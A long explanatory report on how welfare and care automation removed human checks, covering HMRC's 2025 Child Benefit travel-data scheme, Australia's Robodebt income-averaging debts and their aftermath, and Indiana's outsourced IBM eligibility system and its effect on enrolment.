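# When automation meant to save money removes the human services that oversee it

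## What human staff check in welfare and care

In August 2025, after a pilot, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began the first full rollout of a scheme to find parents who had moved abroad but kept claiming Child Benefit. The scheme matched airline records against HMRC's list of claimants. HMRC dropped a step in which experienced staff first checked for signs that the parent still worked in Britain, and by late October it had stopped payments on 23,794 claims. It later accepted 59% of those claims as valid, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

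The errors were obvious. The airline data included trips that people had booked but not taken, and left out returns by ferry, by train or across the Irish land border. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that HMRC told Simon Pilbrow it had no record of his return from a five-day family holiday in Vienna, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow. Another family lost its payments after a child had a seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume*.

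HMRC also holds payroll-tax records, known as Pay As You Earn (PAYE) records. Someone reading them can often see that a person who supposedly emigrated has been paid a British wage ever since. Reading them takes judgement, because occupational pensions, foreign employers and gaps between jobs make the records harder to interpret. In a 2024 pilot, this check removed 12% of the matches before anyone lost a payment. HMRC meant to use experienced compliance staff for the full scheme, but they were delayed, and it decided the check was too complicated for the temporary workers who filled in.

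HMRC told the auditors that a member of staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments. HMRC had not cut its workforce for the scheme, and a government answer published by the UK Parliament (2025) mentions 180 additional counter-fraud staff. But the process no longer included a skilled check of each case.

Governments, insurers and charities have spent decades moving welfare and care work to software, including benefit claims, home-care assessments, helplines and the first assessment of psychiatric patients. They often do this to save money, and much of what they can save is staff wages. But those staff are often the ones who notice when the software is wrong.

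A **human check** is a point at which a person examines a case and can change the outcome. **Oversight capacity** is the trained staff, time, information and authority available to find and correct a system's errors. The **review share** is the proportion of a system's decisions that a person examines before they take effect. **Escalation** means passing a case from an automated system to a person who can act on it. By HMRC's account, staff made every suspension, so its review share was close to 100%. Its oversight capacity was still poor, because those staff did not look at the payroll.

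### What each job catches

A caseworker takes an application for benefits, gathers the papers and works out what the person is due. Most problems are mundane, such as a missing payslip, a misread question or a child who has moved out. The application for food stamps in the United States (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) is full of confusion and accidental mistakes, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). A caseworker who phones to ask for a missing payslip can prevent a wrongful refusal. Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studies automation in welfare, quotes an Indiana legislator who described the job more broadly, saying caseworkers "try to understand the root causes of problems people are facing".

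Fraud investigators usually start from a database match, and much of their work is checking whether it is right. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Federal Requirements to Protect Individual Rights in State Unemployment Compensation Overpayment Prevention* (2015) requires state staff to verify a match independently, tell the claimant what it shows and hear the answer before they declare an overpayment. The department also tells states to check weekly earnings with the employer, even when the employer supplied the original wage figure. A finding of fraud also requires intent, which wage records don't show. Massachusetts staff ask why the overpayment arose and how far the claimant knew, or should have known, to give correct information, according to Mass Legal Services' *Fraud/Fault Determinations under §69(a) and 25(j) of Chapter 151A*. The federal guidance forbids automated systems from making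 such findings because they depend on credibility and intent.

A home-care assessor visits disabled or frail people and judges how much paid help they need. Until 2013, the assessor in Arkansas was a nurse who asked about 30 questions and then set the weekly hours of help, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*. The visit can matter as much as the questions because people understate their symptoms, out of pride or habit. A nurse may see a man holding on to the wall as he says he gets around well enough.

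Helpline workers and triage clinicians rely mostly on what they hear and see. A helpline worker has to judge, while talking with someone in distress, whether that person is in danger. Slurred speech or a long pause before "I'm fine" may be the only sign. A triage clinician makes the first assessment of a patient, which determines how urgently the patient is seen and by whom. The clinician can ask a follow-up question when an answer on the form doesn't match how the patient looks or sounds.

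Child protection hotlines combine several of these jobs. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes one American county where a hotline worker writes down the allegation and a team of about five social workers meets, usually the next weekday morning, to decide whether to send an investigator. The team has only minutes per family to check past reports and criminal justice records and to hear what colleagues remember from earlier visits. It sends an investigator in about 30% of cases.

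*Matching Design with Algorithms and Applications to Foster Care* (2024) notes that caseworkers routinely use qualitative information that is hard to encode, and treats the caseworkers as a check on an algorithm's systematic errors. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) summarises fieldwork in which child welfare workers corrected risk tools by overriding bad recommendations or by adjusting the inputs until the tool gave a sensible answer. An adjusted input may leave no trace, so a manager who reads the logs would see a tool that works and staff who merely agree with it.

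### Four kinds of automation

*Rules that calculate* replace the judgement at the end of the job, but staff still collect the data. From 2016, nurses in Arkansas still asked patients questions, by then more than 280 of them, but a formula sorted each patient into one of 23 groups, which determined their hours of care.

*Scores that recommend* give staff a number for each case and leave the decision to them. The social workers Grimon and Mills studied could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would end up in foster care, and they were free to ignore it. American states are now buying similar tools for food aid. Blake reports in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have invested in AI to flag possible errors.

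Some computer systems issue formal decisions without anyone examining the case, which is called auto-adjudication. Michigan's unemployment agency once made fraud findings this way. When the state reviewed a set of those findings, it found that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

*Chatbots that converse* replace the person who listens. The other three kinds usually leave a file that somebody could open later. When a chatbot misses a sign of danger, the conversation may end, and no person learns that it took place unless the designers have built in escalation to a person.

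Most of the famous welfare cases did not involve AI in the modern sense. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people by averaging their annual income. Arkansas used a fixed formula, Michigan's system applied written rules to matched records, and Indiana replaced local caseworkers with online forms and call centres. Machine learning, in which software derives its own weights from past cases, is used in the child protection score and some triage tools. Older helpline chatbots follow scripts, while newer ones run on large language models. A reviewer with the formula and a patient's answers can rework an Arkansas allocation by hand, but nobody can do that with a language model's reply.

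### How a saving removes the check

In rough outline, an agency promises that automation will save money. Skilled staff leave or are never hired, so no one is there to catch errors. The people harmed complain, but no one with the power to fix the problem listens. Because the errors then go uncounted, the system looks cheaper than it is.

The Child Benefit scheme partly followed this pattern. HMRC projected gross savings of £366 million over five years and a return of about £14 for every £1 spent, compared with the £3 the Treasury normally expects. The auditors do not blame that target for the removal of the payroll check. HMRC told them the main reason was staffing, while the aim given to Parliament was "to streamline the process". Staff decided to remove the check at a working-level workshop in May 2025, without a formal risk assessment.

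Phone calls alerted HMRC to the problem. They rose from 4% of open enquiries in the week of 15 September to 16% in the week of 27 October, and HMRC stopped opening new cases. Its count of formal complaints about Child Benefit had not risen. An agency that had closed its phone line and monitored only formal complaints would have had much less warning, though journalists and members of Parliament were also raising the alarm by then.

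Appeals can also fail to reveal problems with a formula. A legislator quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette had seen figures showing that 281 people appealed their home-care hours over two years and 9 won. A disability lawyer told the newspaper that people could win only by showing that the notice was inadequate or that the nurse had recorded something wrongly. They could not win by arguing that the formula gave too few hours, so the low success rate did not show that the formula was accurate.

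HMRC tracked valid and invalid claims and losses prevented, but it could not say how long eligible families had waited for their money. It had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 claimants by April 2026 and had not yet worked out what the repairs cost. Counts of the people harmed also differ. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* gives a figure of over 8,000 eligible claimants, which fits the 8,829 whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through its ordinary process but leaves out another 5,327 whom the late payroll check cleared. American unemployment insurance has a better practice of investigating representative samples of its refusals, as well as its payments, for errors under the U.S. Department of Labor's *ET Handbook No. 395, 5th Edition*.

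Some losses of human checking are easier to see than others. Arkansas removed its check deliberately, through a rule that ended the nurse's discretion on a known date. Attrition is harder to spot because checking gets thinner gradually as people leave and caseloads grow. New Zealand's main public-sector union, the Public Service Association, says this is happening at the Ministry of Social Development, where job cuts have left too few people to monitor a growing number of automated decisions. Its *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) is a press release from an interested party. Its examples of wrongly stopped payments come from a hurried law change that people processed, and its claim about automation is a forecast. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, staff who catch errors still seem to be in place. *AI won’t replace human claims processors,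 VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports a congresswoman's statement that some employees have found claims tools producing incorrect information, amid Democrats' worries about staffing.

An agency can also keep human reviewers but give them too little time, information or power to change the result. This is a **token review**, and HMRC's manual suspensions came close to it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and found that 20 of them restrict only decisions made "solely" by machine, so almost any human signature is enough to avoid the restriction. Seven call for "meaningful" involvement. None of the seven defines this precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the algorithm works, and weigh everything relevant to the case. Green doubts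 that even this is enough, partly because people tend to accept a machine's output even against the evidence, which is called automation bias.

### The case for automating anyway

Services run by human staff also have faults. Eubanks writes that welfare recipients accuse caseworkers of racial and class bias and of treating them like criminals, while conservative politicians accuse caseworkers of incompetence and of colluding with clients. Grimon and Mills calculate that most California children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. SNAP's payment error rate, which counts underpayments as well as overpayments, was 10.62% in fiscal 2025. Two nurses using their discretion may give the same patient different hours of care. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*, a federal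 official told Arkansas that his agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". The patients' lawyer disputed that federal rules required an algorithm.

Human review also costs money that could pay for another nurse or a larger benefit, and a patient stuck on a waiting list gets no human check at all. The Child Benefit scheme did find real losses. Of the claims it suspended, 38% were invalid, and HMRC puts the gross saving at £60 million. Before the scheme, a parent could claim for a newborn and hear nothing more from HMRC until the child turned 16. The auditors want HMRC to keep trying such methods.

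This evidence supports using software more strongly than it supports removing staff. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial of the child protection score and found 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury among children whose teams could see it, with no rise in the overall rate of investigation. About five people still discussed each case, and they did not simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the score also did better than the score would have done alone. They had to simulate that comparison because letting the algorithm decide was not legally or practically possible.

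Checks of that quality slow the process down. When HMRC restarted its scheme in March 2026, it moved the payroll check back to the start of the process, gave parents a month to reply before it stopped any money, and had a separate team review the handling of every case. It opened 50 new enquiries a week, compared with 5,240 at the peak of the first rollout.

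## How a savings target removed human contact in Robodebt

Until 2015, Australia checked welfare recipients' earnings slowly and by hand. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through its Centrelink offices, compared the earnings that recipients declared with the pay that their employers reported to the tax office. This turned up roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Richard Glenn was then acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies. The department ranked the discrepancies by risk and investigated only the 20,000 or so highest-risk ones because it could not afford to investigate the rest.

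When there was a discrepancy, a compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer required the employer to supply more detailed pay records before the department could raise a debt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, described these steps in the overview of its final report, which the blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces.

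The employer's answer mattered because the law tied each payment to what a person actually earned in that fortnight, while the tax data held only a total for the year or for whatever period the employer had entered. Officers sometimes divided the total evenly across the fortnights, a method called income averaging. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they did this rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement, and when other information suggested that the pay had been regular.

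### The 2015 budget measure

In May 2015 the government adopted a package of welfare measures that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from pursuing 866,857 possible overpayments from the three financial years between 2010 and 2013. The old process handled 20,000 files a year, so it would have taken more than four decades to review them all.

The plan therefore worked only if the department did most of the work without staff. The Commission's overview calls this change "critical to achieving the predicted savings" and says the aim was to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" on the department's side. Officials expected nearly every case to run online from start to finish.

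The savings estimate was also weak because it seems to have rested on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of unexamined discrepancies must contain hundreds of thousands of debts. Many discrepancies have innocent causes. Compliance officers had also already worked through the most promising files for each of those years, and the Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the measure went ahead before its designers thought it was ready because of pressure to find savings for the 2015 budget.

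Glenn lists the efficiencies the department expected. The department would stop using its legal powers to get records from employers. Software would send the letters and do much of the calculation, and recipients would type in their own information. Recipients now had to do much of the work that compliance officers had done, without the officers' training or their power to demand records.

The burden of proof moved to recipients along with the work. A recipient got a letter about the discrepancy and had to go online to confirm or correct the employer's figure. If the recipient did not answer, the system averaged the figure, raised a debt and could add a 10% penalty. Some of the earnings were five years old or more, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed, and some recipients did not want to tell a former boss they had been on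 benefits.

The department also made its staff hard to reach. The staff who designed the letters had taken advice on "behavioural insights" and left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Managers told compliance officers to send callers online too. Mr R, a man in Glenn's report, phoned the general complaints line because he didn't know how to use the system. When he asked whether he could get help in person, a staff member told him he would have to use a computer unassisted if he visited an office. His file, like many others that Glenn's office examined, carried the note "if customer contacts please refer them to their online account".

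### How averaging produces a false debt

Suppose a woman works from July to December, the first half of the Australian financial year, and earns A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 in total. She then loses her job. From January to June she claims a benefit and truthfully reports that she is earning nothing. Suppose also, using rates invented to keep the arithmetic simple, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. She receives A$500 for each of 13 fortnights, which is what she is due.

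Her employer, however, has entered the whole financial year as her period of employment. The system divides A$26,000 by 26 fortnights and gets A$1,000.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assigns to her | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | None claimed | A$50 |
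| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

On the averaged figure, her benefit should have fallen by A$450, half of A$900, leaving A$50. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850. With the 10% penalty, it calculates a debt of A$6,435, although she actually owes nothing.

If the employer had entered July to December, dividing the total by 13 would have given the right answer in this case. But employers only had to give the financial year. Even with the right dates, averaging gives the wrong result for anyone whose hours vary from week to week, as casual workers' hours usually do.

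Answering the letter did not necessarily help. The website showed the employer's name and the total pay and asked whether they were correct. Both were correct for the woman in the example, so she might well confirm them, and the system would then average her income. This happened to Mr S, a casual security guard who told Glenn's office that he had claimed benefits only for periods when he had no work. He accepted the annual figure because it was right, and the system calculated a debt of A$3,777.43, which the department later reduced to zero.

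Averaging can also favour the recipient, for instance by moving undeclared earnings out of the fortnights when the person was on benefits. Glenn asked the department whether it had modelled how often its debts would be too high and how often too low, and it had not. But in 2014, before the plan went to Cabinet, the department's own analysis had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

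### Few people replied

The department ran a pilot in two phases in 2015, first with 1,000 people and then with 1,600. Only about 40% made contact, far fewer than the budget had assumed. Under the old process, an officer who got no reply could still write to the employer, but the new process averaged the person's income instead. At that response rate, most people would get an averaged debt. Staff drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department, but a senior manager stopped it from going to her.

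The online system had a limited release to about 1,000 people in mid-2016. In September the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had been through the system, had debts based on averaging.

Many of the letters went to old addresses, or to online accounts that people had stopped checking. Ms B, another complainant in Glenn's report, was overseas when the department wrote to her at her parents' house, where she had not lived for years. Ms G learned of her debt a few days before she gave birth. Her baby was ill, and by the time she could deal with the debt, five weeks later, the department had passed it to a collection agency.

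Critics then publicly claimed that the system had a 20% error rate, because about 20% of the letters had ended with no debt. Glenn rejected the label, partly because the manual process had ended without a debt about as often. That comparison is weak, because compliance officers had investigated only the most suspicious cases. Checking all the others should have turned up many more innocent explanations. The 80% who ended up with debts also included people who had never replied.

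During 2017 the department tried harder to reach people, using registered post, reminders and phone calls. In the version of the scheme that began that February, about 48% of people who received a first letter ended up without a debt, according to the Attorney-General's Department. Better contact may explain some of the rise in that share. But for about six months the department had also stopped applying averaged data to people who had not completed their reviews, so the figure is not strictly comparable with the one for the earlier period.

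### The saving that turned into a cost

The government kept extending the scheme to more years, and the savings it budgeted for grew to A$4.772 billion. The Commission estimated that the scheme saved about A$406 million and cost about A$971 million to run, suspend and unwind, a net cost of A$565 million. The estimate leaves out the wider costs to the economy and society, which the Commission called real but did not try to measure. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, read out both passages from the Commission's report on the day it appeared, according to the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*.

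Some of that money went on the human contact that the plan had meant to avoid. People who could not use the website phoned or visited offices, and the department had to bring in large numbers of workers on short-term contracts and from labour-hire firms. Renée Leon, who became head of the department in 2017, told the Commission that the government had given up on doing almost all reviews online but did not want to hire more permanent public servants. Some staff thought their training was inadequate, and some said they felt unprepared for callers who were talking about suicide.

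The government gave up most of the debts in 2020. It refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. It has since agreed to a further settlement of A$548.5 million, according to the newsletter article *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement*. Adding this to the Commission's figure brings the net cost to more than A$1.1 billion.

The Commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after they were pursued under the scheme. It knew of a third death that appeared to have resulted from a discrepancy letter, and it was confident there had been others. One man who died had told the department in 2015 that he had anxiety and depression and was having suicidal thoughts. The Commission said his file should have carried a warning flag.

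### What staff could and could not have caught

Removing the staff does not fully explain the false debts. In the year before the online launch, department staff applied the new method by hand to about 100,000 discrepancies. They used the same tax data and averaged it when people didn't supply anything better. The Attorney-General's Department records that this manual phase brought a dramatic increase in averaging. The practice was unlawful whether staff or software did it, because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

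Staff could, however, find mistakes in individual cases when they had the time and the right records. Glenn gives figures for five people who had complained to an ombudsman. The system had claimed a total of A$16,211 from them, but after reassessment only three owed anything, and their debts totalled A$1,210. Because these people had complained, the errors in their cases were probably larger than average, but they show how wrong the system could be.

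Ms H had left a job in November 2010, moved away and claimed a benefit. The tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and the system calculated a debt of A$5,874.53. She asked for a reassessment and uploaded bank statements and her contract. A compliance officer reviewed the case and wrongly decided that she had worked all year. A debt collector wrote to her. Staff sent her back to the website, then told her she needed payslips, which she couldn't get because the business had changed hands several times. When she asked the department to contact the employer, an officer told her that this was her responsibility.

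Her file showed that Centrelink had already contacted the employer in December 2010 and confirmed the date she left. In January 2017, after a manual reassessment, the department reduced her debt to zero. An officer who had read the whole file at the start would have had no reason to raise the debt.

Staff had no authority to change the rule itself, even when they knew enough to find the error. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, saw during the manual phase that the process did not collect the information needed to investigate a discrepancy properly. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, and later her directors. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, who in the Commission's view failed to engage with her concerns.

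The 2017 reforms left the same weakness in place. The minister, Alan Tudge, required a manual step before the department could calculate a debt by averaging, but in the three financial years that followed, between 52% and 66% of debts still relied on averaging. The department had restored a person to the process but let that person average income as the software had, so the review was close to a token one for anyone whose income the department averaged.

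The most important step the scheme removed was the enquiry to the employer, which officers had used to find out what a person earned in each fortnight. Without those figures, the department used averages instead. The savings target and the unlawful method were closely linked, since the department could not have pursued 866,857 cases at the promised cost while gathering the evidence that the law required. Officers would probably have stopped many of the false debts if they had kept their old powers, but those who applied the new rules by hand did not stop them. The Commission put more weight on the automation, writing that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did".

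### The checks outside the process

In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. Relying on this advice, a senior official there strongly opposed the plan in January 2015. Officials at Human Services responded by removing the word "averaging" from their brief, and the proposal that went to Cabinet said the department would not change how it assessed income.

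In January 2017 an acting head of Human Services asked for a legal opinion, but Campbell had staff stop work on it. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised Social Services in a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department paid for the draft but never had it finalised.

Complaints did reach the Ombudsman. Approaches about Centrelink rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017, and Glenn opened an investigation. Social Services at first withheld the 2014 advice from his office. When his staff pressed for it, officials handed it over but falsely said that Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. In April 2017 Glenn reported that he was satisfied the debts were accurate, given the information the department had when it raised them. That qualification obscured the problem, which was that the department had stopped collecting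 the information needed to make the debts accurate. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Glenn was much better on staffing. He found that the department had underestimated how many people would need help and had put too few resources into its phone lines. His office had warned in 2015 that moving services online often generates more contact, because people struggle to log in or check on a claim. He advised agencies to fund "adequate manual support during transition periods" and urged Human Services to make help from a person easy to get. He also wanted the department to use its powers to request old pay records when recipients had tried and failed to find them. That would have restored part of the old process, but only for people who knew to ask.

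Unlike the Arkansas patients who appealed their care hours, some Australian recipients got a ruling against the method itself from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, held that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He directed the department to recalculate using fortnightly pay records, which it had the legal power to obtain. The department did not appeal. It generally complied with such rulings in the individual case but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients had little chance of learning about them.

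In 2019 the Ombudsman's office returned to the question of whether the scheme was legal and drafted a section on it. Leon wrote to say that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section. By then two recipients, Masterton and Amato, were preparing or pursuing Federal Court challenges. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, told the department that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged data alone and settled Amato's case, with a court declaration against the practice. It closed the scheme in June 2020.

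### Where things stand in 2026

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission for investigation. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the report of that investigation, found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Campbell and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the plan to Cabinet and later became prime minister. They did not refer anyone to prosecutors, because key admissions from the investigation cannot be used in a criminal trial.

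According to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, about 125,000 people will share A$475 million in compensation under the latest settlement, with payment due before the end of 2026, and the government has promised legislation to exempt the money from tax and benefit income tests.

The anti-corruption investigators made no new recommendations. They thought existing reforms to the budget process and to how agencies answer the Ombudsman should be enough to prevent the same kind of misconduct. Those reforms address officials who mislead one another, but would not by themselves stop an agency from honestly proposing to save money by cutting human checks.

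Other proposals from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address that risk more directly. The Commission called for more face-to-face help for vulnerable people, more social workers, and genuine consultation with frontline staff when an agency designs a new programme. It also wanted agencies to document the assumptions behind any savings they expect from compliance work and give them to the finance department to test. Services Australia, the agency that replaced Human Services, states that the government has accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. A general legal framework for automated decisions is still being planned. *No more Robodebt* (Wright, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a private member's bill proposed compulsory transparency, human oversight and rights of review for such decisions, while federal agencies were extending automation in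 aged care and disability support.

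## What forms and scores leave out in Indiana and in home care

Robodebt's designers stopped collecting the pay records that would have shown what people earned. Indiana lost information in a less obvious way almost a decade earlier, when it stopped giving each family on benefits its own caseworker.

*Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs* (Wu and Meyer, 2023), an economic study of the system that replaced Indiana's old one, describes how caseworkers used to work. Each had a list of families, met them face to face and took them through the whole application. A caseworker who has handled a case for two years may know that the mother is deaf, that her employer pays late and that her birth certificate is already in the file. The caseworker may never write most of this down, because she is the one who will need it. When a payslip fails to arrive, she has some idea why and knows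 whom to phone.

The new system put tasks in a computerised queue, and any free worker took the next one. Applicants spoke to a different operator each time they called. A worker could process a payslip and learn nothing else about the household. In The Nation's *Want to Cut Welfare?*, Fred Gilbert, a retired caseworker who spent more than 30 years with refugee families in Fort Wayne, says, "It's all piecework now." Staff also lost the authority to act on their own initiative to help applicants prove their eligibility.

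### Why the state wanted to change

Indiana had real complaints about its caseworkers. Zach Main, a director at the state's welfare agency, toured its 107 offices after he joined in 2005 and found that each county worked differently. He told Government Technology's *Integration and Outsourcing Simplify Social Services in Indiana* that there were about 2,000 caseworkers and "about 2,000 ways of doing business". By his figures, the agency got 12% of food stamp decisions wrong, and 36% of those about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The Medicaid mistakes usually favoured people who didn't qualify, and one wrong approval for a nursing home could cost US$3,000 a month for the rest of the resident's life. Police had also arrested more than 20 employees for fraud, with an average theft of about US$50,000.

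The old system was hard on applicants too. They had to see their caseworker in person between 8:00 and 4:30 on a working day, as the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Not Block Welfare Modernization in Indiana* pointed out in defence of the new plan. If the caseworker was off sick, the trip was wasted. Analysts estimated more than two million unnecessary trips a year, according to Vaidik (2014) in *State v. Int'l Bus. Machs. Corp*, an appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed.

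Other figures make the old system look less bad. The Nation cites state statistics showing that Indiana misspent 5.3% of its food stamp dollars in 2005. Main counted decisions rather than dollars, so both numbers could be right. Wu and Meyer found that Indiana's food stamp error rates in 2007 were slightly above the national average but below those of Ohio and Michigan. The Los Angeles Times' *Indiana's bumpy road to privatization* reports that from 2001 to 2007 the state wrongly refused or closed food stamp cases less often than the average state.

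Main told Government Technology that reforming the agency from within would have needed a budget increase of more than US$100 million and would not have saved money until after the legislators' next election. Outsourcing was supposed to save money immediately. He put the ten-year cost of the new system at US$1.6 billion, US$341 million less than the agency was on course to spend. The governor, Mitch Daniels, claimed that taxpayers would save US$1 billion.

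### The IBM contract

On 27 December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year, US$1.3 billion contract with IBM, which led a group of companies. People would apply for benefits online or by phone and send their documents to a central office for scanning, and the state would decide eligibility centrally instead of in county offices.

Two states had already tried something similar. In 2004 Florida replaced interviews with online questionnaires and cut its welfare staff by 40%. The Nation reports that the state relied on more than 3,000 community organisations, which received little or no money or training, to provide computer access and help people apply. Many applicants missed out on benefits because of problems with phone interviews and faxed documents. In 2005 Texas hired Accenture, under a US$899 million contract, to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance and other programmes.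 The company wrongly ended Medicaid for 6,000 children, and Texas cancelled the contract in 2007 after a pilot in two counties.

Main thought Indiana had learned from Texas, which in his words had tried to replace experienced caseworkers with "$8-per-hour people off the street". Indiana required its contractor to offer jobs to 1,500 of the agency's 2,200 employees, at the same pay and for at least two years. Most went to Affiliated Computer Services (ACS), the subcontractor that ran the call centre and did the first processing of applications. Indiana therefore kept many experienced workers, at least at first, but they no longer had their own cases.

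State employees still made the final decision on eligibility, as federal food-aid rules required. But they worked from files that other people had put together from scans and phone notes, so they had much less information than before.

### "Failure to cooperate"

The system began in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007. Twice as many people phoned as the planners had expected, and the average wait was about five minutes instead of the planned 90 seconds. Main said that some callers were delighted, because five minutes on the phone was better than taking two buses to the county office. But the waits grew, and The Nation describes applicants in Muncie using up their mobile phone minutes while on hold for 20 or 30 minutes.

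Applicants faxed their papers to a processing centre in Marion, and so many pages disappeared that local advocates called it "the black hole in Marion". Wu and Meyer, citing a book by Eubanks, report a backlog of about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost documents by early 2009. Papers that the agency held only as hard copies, such as birth certificates, also counted as missing, so people had to send them in again even though a caseworker could have pulled them from a drawer.

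One missing or unreadable page was enough for a refusal. The standard reason was "failure to cooperate in establishing eligibility", even if the applicant had sent the page and the fax was lost. An 80-year-old woman in Terre Haute lost her Medicaid because she didn't phone a hotline on a day in 2008 when she was in hospital with heart failure. Legal aid lawyers got it back months later. Eubanks tells of a nun who was playing the organ in church when her interview was due, though she had repeatedly tried to reschedule it.

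The way the agency measured performance made this worse. According to Wu and Meyer, call-centre workers fell so far behind that they sometimes recommended a refusal just to make their figures look more timely, and told applicants to apply again or appeal. Eubanks points out that the state, not IBM, had to pay for the appeal hearings. Hasty refusals therefore cleared the contractor's queue and shifted some of the cost to the state.

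Sheila Perdue left a meeting with the agency thinking she had handed over everything it wanted, according to the ACLU of Indiana, the civil liberties group that took her case. Months later she received a notice that she was losing her benefits for failure to cooperate. The state's Supreme Court ruled partly in her favour in *Perdue v. Gargano*. Dickson (2012) wrote that the agency could refuse food stamps to people who didn't cooperate, but that its notices did not explain enough. Wu and Meyer say the notices never specified the mistake, so a recipient could not tell which page to send again.

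Some of the old casework moved to people outside the agency. At the public library in Muncie, staff and volunteers helped long lines of applicants with the online forms. If someone couldn't use a computer, the helper had to read questions about Social Security numbers and mental health aloud and type in the answers. The library's director told The Nation that volunteers were no substitute for paid staff who were responsible for the work.

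According to the Los Angeles Times, just over 13% of Indiana's food stamp refusals and closures in fiscal 2008 were wrong, more than double the previous year's share and the largest increase in the country. That figure is statewide, but the new system never covered more than 48% of the caseload. Unless error rates also rose sharply in the other counties, the rate where the system was running must have been higher.

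### What happened to enrolment

Wrongful refusals are only part of the loss, since many people give up before anyone refuses them. These people are hard to count because a recession was pushing applications up at the same time. Indiana had introduced the system in stages, so Wu and Meyer could separate its effects from the recession's. After the first 12 counties, the state added 27 in March 2008 and 20 in May, then halted the rollout in January 2009 with 33 of its 92 counties still on the old system.

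Wu and Meyer used records of nearly 3 million recipients to compare enrolment in the two groups of counties before and after the change. They left out the two most populous counties, Marion and Lake, because no automated county resembled them. Their method, difference-in-differences, assumes that enrolment in the two groups would have kept moving in parallel without the change. That seems reasonable, since their food stamp enrolment had done so for 18 years.

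The study covered food stamps, Medicaid and Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which pays cash to poor families with children.

| Programme | Usual time between renewals | Effect on enrolment after one year | Effect four years after the system ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| TANF | 6 months | 24% lower | None |
| Food stamps | 6 to 12 months | 15% lower | 3% lower, not statistically significant |
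| Medicaid | 12 months | 4% lower | 2% lower |

The losses were largest in the programs where people had to renew most often. TANF families are also poorer on average and might find paperwork harder, so Wu and Meyer looked at people who had been receiving TANF, food stamps and Medicaid before the change. Over three years, this group's enrolment fell by 11.5% in TANF and 4.2% in food stamps, but barely changed in Medicaid. The same people were losing one benefit and keeping another, which suggests that the renewal process caused most of the losses.

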